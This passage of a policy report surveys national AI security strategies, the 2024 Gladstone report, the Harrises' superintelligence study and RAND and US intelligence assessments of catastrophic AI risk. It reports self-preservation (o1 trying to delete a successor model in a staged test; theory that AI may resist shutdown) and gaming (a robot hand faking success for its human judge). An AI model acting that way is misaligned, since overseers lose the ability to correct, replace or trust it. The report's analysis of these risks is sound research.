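| Japan | National Security Strategy, 2022; Defense AI Vision, November 2026 | Faster decisions under human command | Third place after the US and China, in the planned revision | Major concern | Rules for supervision and intervention, but no warning of catastrophe |
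| France | National Strategic Review, July 2025 | Targeting, strikes and hybrid attacks | Large European companies and standards | Major concern | Absent from the main passages on AI |
| Germany | National Security Strategy, June 2023; High-Tech Agenda, July 2025 | Minor theme | A tenth of output by 2030 | Major concern | Not a theme |
| India | Military evaluation framework, 2024; AI governance guidelines, November 2025 | Wide adoption in the forces | Indian models and computing | Major concern | Loss of control in a list of risks |
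| South Korea | Defence Innovation 4.0, 2023 | Main theme | Top three, a later presidential goal | Secondary | Not a theme |
| Canada | Defence AI strategy, March 2024; computing strategy, December 2024 | Working with allies | Domestic computing | Significant concern | Responsible use only |
| Australia | National Defence Strategy, 2024 | Autonomous systems with allies | Secondary | Mostly accepted within the alliance | Not a theme |

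Some of these judgements are rough. A computing centre, for example, serves both industry and independence, and a civilian document naturally contains less about weapons than a military one.

The seven states discussed here worry more about dependence than about coming first in AI, since none of them expects to overtake both the United States and China. Japan and South Korea nevertheless want third place, France wants to stay in the race, and Germany has set itself a numerical target. These four are competing for a position from which the leaders can't easily dictate to them, so avoiding dependence is often their reason for competing. Putting dependence first describes South Korea and Australia least well, because their defence documents give priority to military effectiveness.

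### The argument about dependence

Dependence is arguably the main threat that AI poses to these countries, though it is not the main threat to any of them overall. France puts Russia first, and Japan describes China as its greatest strategic challenge.

If an army uses AI to sort intelligence and choose targets, as governments plan, and ministries and companies also rely on it, whoever supplies the AI has some influence over all of them. One of the French review's eleven objectives is to guarantee the country's "decision-making sovereignty". A government can lose some of that sovereignty without being invaded. It may hesitate to oppose a state that could slow down its hospitals, or it may rely mainly on a foreign company's software to understand a crisis. Macron writes in the preface that Europeans became used to letting others design their security, and that this era is over.

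Suppliers' governments can restrict access, as the United States showed in January 2025, when the Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced AI chips most countries could import. It exempted 18 allies and partners, including the other six countries in the table, but not India. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. India lost little, but for four months its AI plans depended on a US decision it had no part in.

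Private companies can also cut customers off. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Microsoft restored them after Nayara went to court. These were ordinary office services, not AI, but a refinery or an army that depended on a foreign AI model would be hurt more by a cutoff.

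People can hold this view without believing that the United States is hostile, because even a friendly supplier can change its product, obey a new law or serve its home country's armed forces first in a shortage. The French government adds that dependence tends to deepen, as foreign companies take European data, hire European scientists and buy promising start-ups that cannot raise enough money at home. By the time a government decides that it needs its own supplier, the scientists and companies that could have built one may be gone.

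Japan's revised AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet approved on 14 July 2026, seeks to avoid excessive dependence on any one country or company. Jiji Press' *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan* reports that the government intends to develop domestic AI for problems specific to Japan. The plan also calls for education to keep dependence on AI from weakening people's own abilities, a problem that buying from Japanese companies would not solve.

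The best objection to domestic AI is that it may not provide much independence. A French or Indian company can train its own model and still need chips designed by Nvidia and made by TSMC, both on the French list of dominant firms. The country would then have paid for a model and kept the dependence that is hardest to remove. The domestic model may also be worse. If it is a year behind the best American one, soldiers and companies must use a weaker model every day to protect against a cut-off that may never happen.

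Roche's graded approach is a reasonable answer to part of this, because it reserves the expensive kind of independence for the most sensitive uses. Japan's aim of becoming indispensable is another, but most countries would struggle to copy it, since few make a product that nobody else can.

### Catastrophic risk in these documents

The table mostly supports the second claim, that catastrophic risk is almost absent. The French and Japanese documents usually attribute harm from AI to a person or a state. Both countries warn about weaponization, for instance. The French government says that the use of AI in cyberattacks carries an obvious risk of proliferation, and The Straits Times reports that Japan's vision warns of disinformation and cyberattacks.

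It is understandable that some of the older documents omit loss of control over AI, because few governments discussed it before 2023. But Japan's 2022 strategy, like the American and British ones, did cover dangers not caused by an enemy. The Government of Japan wrote that climate change and infectious disease put "the very existence of humankind at risk", but it did not include AI among these dangers.

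The French review of 2025 is harder to excuse. At Britain's AI summit in November 2023, all seven governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. France set up a national institute for evaluating AI in January 2025, and the secretariat that Roche heads helps to steer it. As in Britain, officials who worked on security strategy were therefore close to people who study what advanced models might do.

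India's governance guidelines of November 2025 come closest to an exception, listing loss of control among the risks of AI, alongside malicious use and discrimination. But the guidelines come from the technology ministry and mostly favour voluntary measures, so they are weak evidence of what India's generals or security advisers think. South Korea has gone further in law. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is mainly meant to promote the industry, but it also requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce safety risks.

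Japan's Defense AI Vision is a more doubtful exception. 日本時事新聞 describes rules against trusting AI too readily, defences against attackers who tamper with its data, and plans for continuing a mission when the AI is unavailable. The ability to stop a system or return to an earlier version would help if an agent began to act against its operators' intentions, but it would help much less if the system had copied itself elsewhere or learned to hide what it was doing. The ministry's stated concerns are more ordinary than these. The July revision of the AI Basic Plan, which followed Anthropic's introduction of its Claude Mythos model, calls for a substantial expansion of Japan's AI Safety Institute, citing the growing danger of cyberattacks.

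## AI as a possible catastrophe: the 2024 Gladstone report

In February 2024 Gladstone AI, a four-person company, gave the US State Department *Defense in Depth*, a study that names human extinction as a possible result of advanced AI and proposes making some AI training illegal. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) worry at least as much about American companies as about foreign rivals, because they think the companies are building systems that nobody yet knows how to secure or control.

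### How the State Department came to order it

Brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris ran an AI start-up until OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, convinced them that models would keep improving as developers made them larger. They told VentureBeat that they left the company to study the dangers. TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI* reports that they began briefing US officials in 2021. Many officials agreed the risks were serious but thought another department should deal with them. Late that year the brothers found a receptive team in the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which works on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to monitor AI risks too. Gladstone, which the brothers had founded with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department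 official, won the contract. The State Department did not tell TIME what it decided about monitoring AI.

Sources differ on when the department commissioned the study. TIME, citing public records, reports that it did so in November 2022, under a contract worth $250,000. Gladstone's website, as quoted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*, gives October. The gap between inviting bids and signing a contract may explain the difference. On either date, officials almost certainly acted before ChatGPT came out on 30 November, so they were not reacting to the public excitement about it.

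Gladstone spent thirteen months on the action plan and spoke to more than 200 people, including officials in the American, British and Canadian governments, staff of cloud companies, security experts, and formal and informal contacts at the leading AI laboratories. In GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris said that Gladstone also sought out people who doubted the risks. It held workshops where weapons specialists from across the US government looked for flaws in the analysis.

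The report's first page carries the usual notice that its views are not the government's. A State Department official repeated this to CNN's Matt Egan for his article *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene*. In a 2025 online comment, Edouard Harris recalled strong resistance "behind the scenes" to printing the words "extinction" and "AGI", but did not say who had resisted.

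### The argument

The argument starts with competition between companies. Harris and colleagues write that all the leading laboratories have said they intend or expect to build AGI by the end of the decade. They define AGI as a system that outperforms humans in every economically or strategically relevant field, for example by making long-term plans that would probably work in the real world. If the first company to build AGI takes most of the profit, every laboratory has a strong reason to spend on more capable models and much less reason to spend on security and safety work that earns nothing. TIME quotes Harris and colleagues as conceding that some laboratories still do this work "out of genuine concern".

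Poor security raises the risk of weaponization, because a hostile state that cannot build the best model may be able to steal it. The Gladstone report's examples of weaponization include designing biological weapons, running huge disinformation campaigns and controlling swarms of drones. In one scenario that Egan quotes, someone types a single sentence asking for an untraceable attack on the North American electric grid, and the system produces one that works. The report acknowledges that no model could do this in early 2024 and bases its case on the direction of progress.

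Neglected safety research raises the risk of loss of control. If training produces a system that pursues some goal and plans well, more resources would usually help it achieve that goal, whatever it is, and being switched off would prevent it from doing so. A good enough planner might therefore gather resources and resist being shut down, though nobody programmed it to do either. The Gladstone report cites a mathematical paper by Alexander Turner and others, which showed that the best strategies for most goals tend to keep options open in this way. But that result is about ideal strategies in simplified environments, and a trained model may not follow an ideal strategy for any goal. The most disputed step in the argument is probably how far the result applies to real systems.

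*On the Gladstone Report*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), is the fullest outside review of the long version. According to him, the report acknowledges that it had to rely on theory here because direct evidence was lacking on both sides. He accepts its conclusion but thinks it describes the danger too narrowly, as a failure to give a system the right goals. He says people might also hand over control on purpose, because companies that let AI make their decisions would beat those that didn't.

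Proliferation makes both risks worse, because each additional holder of a powerful model might use it in an attack or lose control of it. The spread is also hard to reverse. Nobody can recall model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from everyone who has copied them, or chips from a country that has already imported them. The Gladstone report concludes that ordinary policymaking is too slow, and that the US government should start with measures it can take quickly.

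### The five lines of effort

The plan has five parts, which the authors call lines of effort:

1. In the first one to three years, the executive branch would set up an "AI Observatory" to follow the field, impose interim safety rules on developers, create a task force to oversee them, and tighten controls on chips and other supplies.
2. Officials would get training in how AI works, agree on the warning signs of an AI emergency, and write contingency plans for several scenarios.
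3. The government would pay for safety research, including work on alignment that would still hold for AGI, and would develop technical standards.
4. Congress would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with the power to write rules and license developers. It would also pass laws on civil and criminal liability.
5. The United States would seek to put the safeguards into international law, found an International AI Agency to check compliance, and control the supply chain together with its allies.

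The parts overlap deliberately, following the engineering principle of defence in depth, which uses several layers of protection so that one failure does not cause a disaster. The Gladstone report called for a wide margin of safety because it considered the possible harm extreme and its likelihood very uncertain. It also warned that some of its recommendations might be flawed and needed expert review.

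The fourth part would change the industry most. Under the system Mowshowitz describes, a developer that ignored an order to stop could face criminal charges. In an emergency the agency could suspend licences, order a company to shut off particular abilities, or declare a general moratorium. Companies could sue for their losses afterwards if the danger turned out not to justify the order. Developers of smaller models would be liable for harm their models did, but could choose to enter the licensing system for protection against some of that liability. A company unsure how dangerous its model was would have to weigh the burden of regulation against the risk of being held liable.

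The Gladstone report proposed that laboratories voluntarily stop before training runs of 10²⁶ operations if the government could not impose binding rules. Mowshowitz thought there was no chance of this without much stronger evidence of danger.

### Breakout time

The Gladstone report proposes a measure called the AI breakout timeline to help a licensing agency decide how much computing power is too much. It is the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system equal to the current state of the art. Nuclear experts use a similar measure when they estimate how long a country would need to make enough material for one bomb. The measure is meant to give governments time to respond. If a contingency plan takes a year to carry out, officials will want any newcomer to be more than a year away from a dangerous system.

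The plan's worked example aims for a limit under which training an equivalent of GPT-4 would take 18 months, under worst-case assumptions. At its simplest, the calculation divides the number of operations needed for training by the number an actor can perform each second. Mowshowitz cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4. Spread over 18 months, or about 47 million seconds, that is roughly 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. About 1,100 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do this at 40% of their rated speed. A company with 350,000 of them, the number Meta planned to have by the end of 2024, could in principle finish in about two days. These rough figures illustrate why Gladstone paid so much attention to who owns chips. TIME reports that Gladstone wanted the government to consider requiring exported chips to contain technology that reveals large training runs.

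Better algorithms shorten the breakout time even if nobody buys another chip. If they cut the operations required to a third each year, 1,100 chips that first needed 18 months would need six months after a year of such progress. Regulators would have to lower the computing power they allowed every year to keep the timeline at 18 months. To address this, the Gladstone report suggested that the agency could explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, but conceded that this might hurt American companies and prove unworkable. It also accepted that controls on computing power might eventually stop working.

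### The compute tiers and later models

The full report sorts models into four tiers by the number of operations used to train them. The table gives the tiers as Mowshowitz describes them, with examples of models that would fall into each.

| Tier | Operations | Proposed treatment | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10²³ | Largely free to proceed | Gemma 3 270M (Google, 2025) |
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Developers must test for higher ability | Qwen3-4B (Alibaba, 2025), before testing |
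| 3 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | Weights kept secure, strict safety conditions | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI, 2022), Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, 2025) |
| 4 | Above 10²⁵ | Too dangerous to develop for now | GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023), Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) |

The placement of the three open models of 2025 uses the standard approximation that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, or piece of text. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, or 50 times the top tier's threshold. Leading developers rarely publish these numbers, so outsiders can't place the models of 2026 exactly, but the best of them are almost certainly in the top tier too.

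The example tiers are out of date, partly because the industry passed the top threshold long ago. TIME described the example ban as starting just above GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, but by the estimate Mowshowitz cites, 10²⁵ would have been slightly below GPT-4. The two accounts may differ because OpenAI never published GPT-4's training compute. Either way, applying the rule now would mean withdrawing systems that hundreds of millions of people use.

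Computing power has also become a worse guide to ability. Kimi K2 took about a seventh of the computing power that GPT-4 did, and it does better on most tests of coding and mathematics. To identify unexpectedly dangerous systems, the Gladstone report proposed moving a Tier 2 model up to Tier 3 if it scored 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. But Alibaba reports a score of about 73% for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary free model small enough to run on a laptop.

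In a reply to Mowshowitz, Edouard Harris wrote that the numbers showed how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds and were never recommendations. He and his co-authors expected any fixed number to go out of date quickly. This is a fair defence of the method, and the executive summary also says that regulators should set and update their own thresholds. Mowshowitz answered that readers would treat the examples as proposals anyway, so the report should have used numbers its authors would really choose. He suggested 10²⁷ as the lowest realistic level for an outright ban.

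The European Union's AI Act also uses 10²⁵ operations as a threshold. Above that level, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties have been much less disruptive than a ban at the same threshold would have been.

### Objections to the evidence

Many of the most alarming passages come from unnamed sources. One said that if a certain laboratory released its next model openly, this would be "horribly bad" and the model could "break democracy". The authors also asked laboratory staff to estimate the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. According to Egan, the answers ranged from 4% to 20%, and the authors warned that these estimates were informal and probably biased. No such incident clearly happened in 2024, as someone who put the risk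 at 4% would also have expected.

Mowshowitz objected that the report quotes only three insiders who say laboratories are unprepared for losing control of AI. A sceptic could reasonably assume that these were the three most worried of the 200 people interviewed. He wanted to know what share of those interviewed thought their laboratory was unprepared. Jeremie Harris has said that the team consulted doubters and invited criticism, which makes it less likely that they heard only one side, but he did not give that share. The insiders' anonymity is easier to defend, since employees who criticize their company's security could lose their jobs.

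Laboratory staff may also be poor judges of how close AGI is. AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025), which discusses the industry in general rather than Gladstone, argues that AI companies constantly predict AGI because the promise attracts investors. Employees who own shares benefit from the same belief. To check for this kind of bias, the Harrises later compared 12 current and former researchers' views on losing control of AI, and found no noticeable difference between those who had money in the laboratories and those who did not. The sample is small, though, and former employees may keep the assumptions of their old workplace.

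Gladstone had interests of its own. It sold AI briefings to government employees, and it recommended in its plan that the government invest heavily in educating officials about AI. Beall left the company to start a political fund called Americans for AI Safety, which launched the day the report came out. In a press release, Gladstone AI (2024) also described itself as the first company to deliver a GPT-4 application to the US Air Force, so it was selling a product built on the kind of model it wanted the government to regulate.

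The brothers answered that the government needed technical advice from someone independent of big technology companies, and that they had seen nobody else providing it. They also pointed to their time at Y Combinator, the start-up programme that Sam Altman then ran, as proof that they wished the industry well. The recommendation on education deserves more scrutiny than the others because Gladstone stood to profit from it directly, although a firm interested only in selling training had little reason to propose prison sentences for its potential clients.

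Another common suspicion in Washington at the time concerned effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded much work on AI risk. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* refers to an earlier debate about a "web" of effective altruists in AI security circles. Mowshowitz writes that the movement neither funded Gladstone nor had links with it.

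### Objections to the remedies

Of all their proposals, the authors most expected people to dislike the ban on releasing powerful models' weights. Openly available models help researchers, small companies and countries that cannot afford their own. Greg Allen, an AI policy expert at CSIS, asked TIME whether developers would move to Europe, where American law does not apply. Edouard Harris said that the authors had spent a long time looking for an alternative. They were persuaded that a ban was needed because anyone with the weights can cheaply remove a model's safeguards, after which, he said, "all you can do is just take the damage."

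Both points have held up. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, confirms that developers cannot recall them and users can get round their safeguards. It also finds that they are rapidly catching up with closed models. Allen asked about Europe, but many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. An American ban would not stop anyone from downloading the Chinese models, so its main effect could be to remove the American alternatives.

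Mowshowitz expected the example thresholds, if adopted as written, to seriously harm American competitiveness and push development mostly to Britain and other friendly countries. He also thought the report left out the best arguments against regulation, which are that governments often write bad rules and that large companies learn to use those rules against smaller competitors. He still supported licensing because he thought doing nothing would be worse. According to Egan, the report acknowledged that regulation could "prove harmful" if AGI came more slowly than expected.

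Some critics accept the need for rules but would design them differently. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should apply to large AI developers rather than to particular models or uses. This avoids some of the trouble with tiers, because a large company would still be covered if its engineers found a cheaper way to train models. It would do less to address a small group that builds something dangerous with little computing power. LawAI, a legal research institute, defends numerical thresholds in its comments on a California report. It compares them to speed limits, which are also arbitrary at the margin, but adds that officials will need to keep updating the thresholds.

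China is the largest gap in the plan's international proposals. The Gladstone report recommends a treaty and an agency to verify it, but it also recommends that the United States and its allies control the supply of chips. As Mowshowitz points out, China would have little reason to sign an agreement that kept it dependent on its rivals. If China did not sign, strict limits at home would make it harder for the allies to stay ahead.

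### What became of the recommendations

When CNN asked about the report, a White House spokesperson pointed to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and urged Congress to legislate. Allen had told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to ban large training runs without an outside shock. Congress has not created the licensing agency, capped the computing power used in training, or outlawed open weights, and the International AI Agency does not exist. In a follow-up guide released in June 2024, Gladstone asked Congress to explore licensing, liability and whistleblower protection.

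The US government has reversed some measures that were in line with Gladstone's recommendations. Biden's order had required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). That May, his administration also dropped a chip export rule that had restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained above the same threshold. On open models, Trump's AI Action Plan recommends the opposite of what Gladstone wanted.

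The same plan nevertheless includes ideas close to the second and third lines of effort. AGORA's summary lists evaluations of AI systems, assessments of national security risks and biosecurity measures, alongside the research on interpretability. The AGI committee that Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up has some of the tasks Gladstone proposed for its observatory, such as forecasting. Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary testing, Executive Order 14409, is another partial match, and the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* calls it a significant shift in the federal approach. None of this proves that officials were following Gladstone, because many other people were asking for tests and research, and Britain had opened its testing institute before the report came out.

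State and foreign governments have gone further towards the safety rules for developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares several sets of rules and commitments for frontier AI. Nearly all include protecting model weights from theft, and most include whistleblower protections. Many require developers to report serious incidents (within 72 hours in New York). The main difference from licensing is that companies can train and release models without prior permission. Requiring permission is still only a proposal, as in *Check Before Launch*, from the Washington think tank Third Way, which calls for mandatory evaluation before any new frontier model reaches the public.

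### The 2025 superintelligence project

A year after *Defense in Depth*, the brothers published a study with a different aim. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) sets out how the US government could build and secure a superintelligence. They define this as AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks. They cite the China commission's call for a Manhattan Project and Aschenbrenner's essay as signs that such a programme might come suddenly. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence officers and data-centre builders.

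Much of the study is about spies and saboteurs. In November 2024 the brothers and former special forces operators visited an AI data centre that had cost about $2 billion. One of the operators thought he could destroy a key component for less than $20,000, and the centre's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months. The brothers also examined the small controller chips that monitor servers and keep running when the server is off. One Taiwanese company makes about 70% of them, and an attacker who controlled these chips could gain deep access to the servers. The brothers recommend American-made replacements, and new data centres designed from the start to withstand attacks by states.

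They are more certain about theft than their public evidence supports. They write that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory, and conclude that the United States has no lead until this changes. They recall insiders telling them that model weights were regularly stolen. But the public cases they list involve stolen trade secrets at Google, deceptive emails to OpenAI staff, and a Microsoft encryption key, rather than model weights. Mowshowitz noted in 2024 that no stolen weights had turned up in public. This doesn't show that the insiders were wrong, because a competent thief would keep the weights secret.

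The brothers still take loss of control seriously, and by 2025 they could cite experiments as well as theory. They report that in one staged test, OpenAI's o1 model found memos saying its developers would soon replace it, and tried to delete its successor in 13% of cases. The alignment researchers they spoke to typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence at 10% to 80%. The brothers are more optimistic and think people can solve the problem "well enough" for a national project, but they give little explanation for the difference.

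The brothers want several safeguards inside the project. Leaders responsible for strategy, security and control would all have to approve the most dangerous training runs. An official with technical expertise would track the risk of losing control and report directly to the project's head. Researchers would have legal protection when they told the project's leaders that they disagreed with their laboratory's managers. The brothers also ask for something like the nuclear chain of command, because a few people controlling an obedient superintelligence could escape every existing check on their power.

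The Harrises' attitude to competition has changed the most since 2024. In *Defense in Depth*, they and Beall warned that countries might start an AGI arms race and proposed limits to calm the race between companies. In 2025 the Harrises wrote that the race to superintelligence "is already on". They want the American project to disrupt its rivals' projects, although they admit that secretly tampering with a foreign model could cause dangerous escalation or make that model behave uncontrollably. They also favour chips that could verify an international agreement, if one becomes possible, as a way out of the race.

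The two aims conflict most sharply if China is close to superintelligence and American researchers do not trust their own methods of control. The brothers raise this case and write that one thing would be among the best to have available, but they blacked out what it is in the public version.

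## Catastrophic AI risk in other official studies and intelligence assessments

While Gladstone was presenting its plan in 2024, another US department, Homeland Security, was waiting for a study it had requested from RAND on whether AI could wreck civilization. RAND was much more sceptical than Gladstone. Scientists and intelligence analysts have also written about the subject for governments. The Gladstone report is unusual mainly in its remedies. Some of the other reports also mention human extinction, but none of them proposes making any AI training illegal.

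### The assessment that Congress ordered

In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defence bill. The act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk. The law, as quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide, and existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Its reporting section, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 6, Domestic Security*, gave the department a year to send Congress the first report and requires another every ten years. RAND's study came out at the end of October 2024, about ten months after that deadline.

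Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, reviewed unclassified research on the six hazards named in the law and looked 30 years ahead. For AI, they had to consider accidents as well as attacks. Their results do not necessarily reflect the department's opinion, according to the standard disclaimer. The table summarizes how they judged each hazard.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk in the next decade |
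|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | An object 3 km across about every 10 million years | Geological record and observations of near-Earth asteroids | Steady or falling |
| Supervolcanoes | A supereruption about every 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, limited on when, where and with what global effects | Steady or falling |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Rising |
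| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming of over 4°C | Good on near-term temperatures, weak on tipping points | Rising |
| Pandemics | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for accidents or engineered pathogens | Rising |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Rising, by an unknown amount |

The firmest numbers are for the two natural hazards. Willis and colleagues put the annual chance of a supereruption at 6.7 in 100,000, or about 0.2% over 30 years. They described how each catastrophe might unfold and where someone could intervene to stop it, rather than build the whole study around such figures, for two reasons. First, evidence is sparse for several of the hazards, and for one as new as AI they would have had low confidence in any probability, even one from a careful survey of experts. Second, people multiply probability by consequence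 mainly to compare risks, and these six arise from such different processes that a ranking would hide more than it revealed.

Willis and colleagues use "deep uncertainty" to mean that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, which models describe a process, what probabilities to put into them, or how to value the outcomes. That seems a fair description of AI risk, but they treat AI and nuclear war differently. Their summary gives the range of published estimates for nuclear war, though that range is almost too wide to be useful. It leaves out the estimates cited in the AI chapter, which they present as an indication of opinion in the field. In a 2022 survey of 559 machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI's long-run effect would be "extremely bad", for example human extinction. The figure in a similar 2019 survey was 2%.

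### What RAND concluded about AI

Willis and colleagues treat AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, "like pouring gas on a fire", because AI, unlike an asteroid, has no physical effect of its own. They think AI is least likely to cause a nuclear war by setting off a weapon by itself. They consider it more likely that a leader would order retaliation after a faulty AI system gave a false warning of incoming missiles. A government might also strike first because it overestimated its AI's ability to find the other side's weapons. AI could also help someone design a pathogen that causes a pandemic, but that person would still have to make it in a laboratory. Overall, they found inadequate evidence that AI's contribution to such dangers would lead to a global catastrophe within 30 years.

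They were more dismissive of the idea that AI itself might take over and leave humanity powerless. They considered the likelihood over a century unknowable, found "no compelling evidence" that it could happen in the next 30 years, and described the scenarios as thought exercises rather than evidence-based concerns. They also asked what a very capable system that had escaped human control would do to cause a catastrophe. This is a good question, and people who worry about loss of control often answer it vaguely.

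The 30-year claim is the weakest part of the chapter. Its footnote cites an article about AI consciousness and a paper on whether sudden jumps in language models' abilities are an illusion. Neither addresses whether people could lose control of a capable system, which could happen even if the system were not conscious and had improved gradually. Willis and colleagues warn in their chapter on method that low confidence in an outcome does not mean it is improbable. "No compelling evidence" is therefore best read as describing the research available in 2024. Research since then includes staged tests in which models tried to avoid being replaced.

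RAND's chapter still describes many of the problems on which the Gladstone argument depends. Willis and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained a robot hand to grab a ball and had a person judge from a video feed whether it had succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to be holding the ball. They also cite early work suggesting that training a model to be honest might make it better at deception, and they warn that a hostile AI system might be hard to shut down, much as computer worms can copy themselves faster than people delete them. Unlike Harris and colleagues eight months earlier, they do not explain how these problems could together lead to catastrophe.

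The two studies also give different advice. RAND recommended that governments fund research to reduce the uncertainty, and draw up plans once adequate evidence supports an assessment. For AI, that mostly means research. RAND's list of possible measures includes a pause in AI development until safety protocols exist, but it marks response and recovery for AI as "not applicable" because nobody can say what the disaster would look like. The Gladstone report treated the same uncertainty as a reason for a wide margin of safety. Nine months later, another RAND study, for the British government, recommended ways to prepare for a loss-of-control emergency, which suggests that some planning is possible before anyone knows exactly what would go wrong.

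### The Homeland Security study of AI and weapons

The Department of Homeland Security had meanwhile studied a narrower subject, the effect of AI on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Axios' *DHS* (2024) traces the study to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The department's office for countering weapons of mass destruction did the analysis with its cyber security agency, according to Nextgov's *AI could be tapped to design weapons of mass destruction, DHS warns* (2024). They delivered it to the White House in April 2024, and it became public in late June.

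Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes officials' warning that wide access to advanced AI might bring new risks from "malign actors' enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks". Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the weapons office, told GZERO Media that AI would "lower barriers to entry for all actors", and that the aim was to limit the dangers without losing the benefits for chemistry and biology. An attacker would still need a laboratory, but Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reports that officials worried cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, might let someone develop the parts of a weapon unnoticed. RAND had also seen the laboratory as the main obstacle, but had not considered cloud laboratories.

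The study's title names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but the study concentrates on the first two, as CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI's Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024) notes. The executive order directed officials to study how people might misuse AI to make such weapons and how AI might help counter them, so AI systems escaping their operators' control were outside the study's scope. The contributors included private AI laboratories, whose staff could have discussed that risk.

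### The Annual Threat Assessments, 2023 to 2026

The US intelligence agencies' joint assessments come out every year, so they show better than any single study how official attention has moved.

The assessment of February 2023, which came about two months after the release of ChatGPT, discussed AI mostly as a technology that China was developing. A short section on technology warned more generally that AI and biotechnology were spreading faster than governments and companies could set rules or prevent dangerous outcomes. This comes close to treating AI as a hazard in itself, but the agencies did not describe an accident or a loss of control.

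A year later, the agencies reported more about rivals' use of AI. They listed China's uses for it, including mass surveillance and "intelligent weapons", and noted that Chinese influence campaigns were experimenting with generative AI. They also reported that Russia was using AI to make deepfakes. They repeated their concern about rules for new technology in similarly general terms.

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *2025 Annual Threat Assessment* (2025), the first of the second Trump administration, has no heading for AI or technology. Its contents page lists one chapter on criminals and terrorists and another on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The assessment discusses AI under the country using it, which leaves no obvious place for dangers that can't be attributed to a particular actor. The agencies judged that China was seeking to displace the United States as the top AI power by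 2030, as Dawn reported, and that its armed forces probably planned to use language models for deception and fake news.

AI returned in the March 2026 assessment with its own section, and Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) called it a major subtheme. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) described AI as "a defining technology for the 21st century" and wrote that leading in it gives the United States a first-mover advantage, but that other powers' progress is challenging this advantage. The agencies described China as the most capable competitor and wrote that it still aims for first place by 2030. They also noted that armed forces had used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions. Defense One pointed out that the discussion of AI no longer included disinformation, which had been prominent in 2024.

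The section also contains the clearest statement about control in any of the four assessments. The agencies wrote that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". They added that military and intelligence uses of AI carry risks, and that people must engineer systems carefully to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before deploying them widely. This is unusual in a threat assessment because it is closer to advice than to a judgement about what someone will do. Elsewhere in the document the agencies attach words such as "probably" and "almost certainly" to their judgements, but they do not estimate how likely people are to lose control of AI or describe how it might happen.

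The assessments rarely mention criminals using AI. In 2026 the agencies described ransomware groups moving to faster, high-volume attacks and terrorists recruiting teenagers online, without mentioning AI in either case. Earlier assessments mentioned criminal use only in passing, if at all. All four years' assessments treated AI mainly as a capability of rivals, and only those from 2023, 2024 and 2026 discussed it as a hazard in itself, in a sentence or two each.

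### Global Trends

The agencies' annual threat assessments concentrate on the year ahead. The National Intelligence Council, the body of senior analysts that coordinates them, also used to publish a longer-range forecast every four years. The 2021 edition, *Global Trends 2040*, predicted that AI would benefit almost every part of life and discussed its effects on jobs, surveillance and war.

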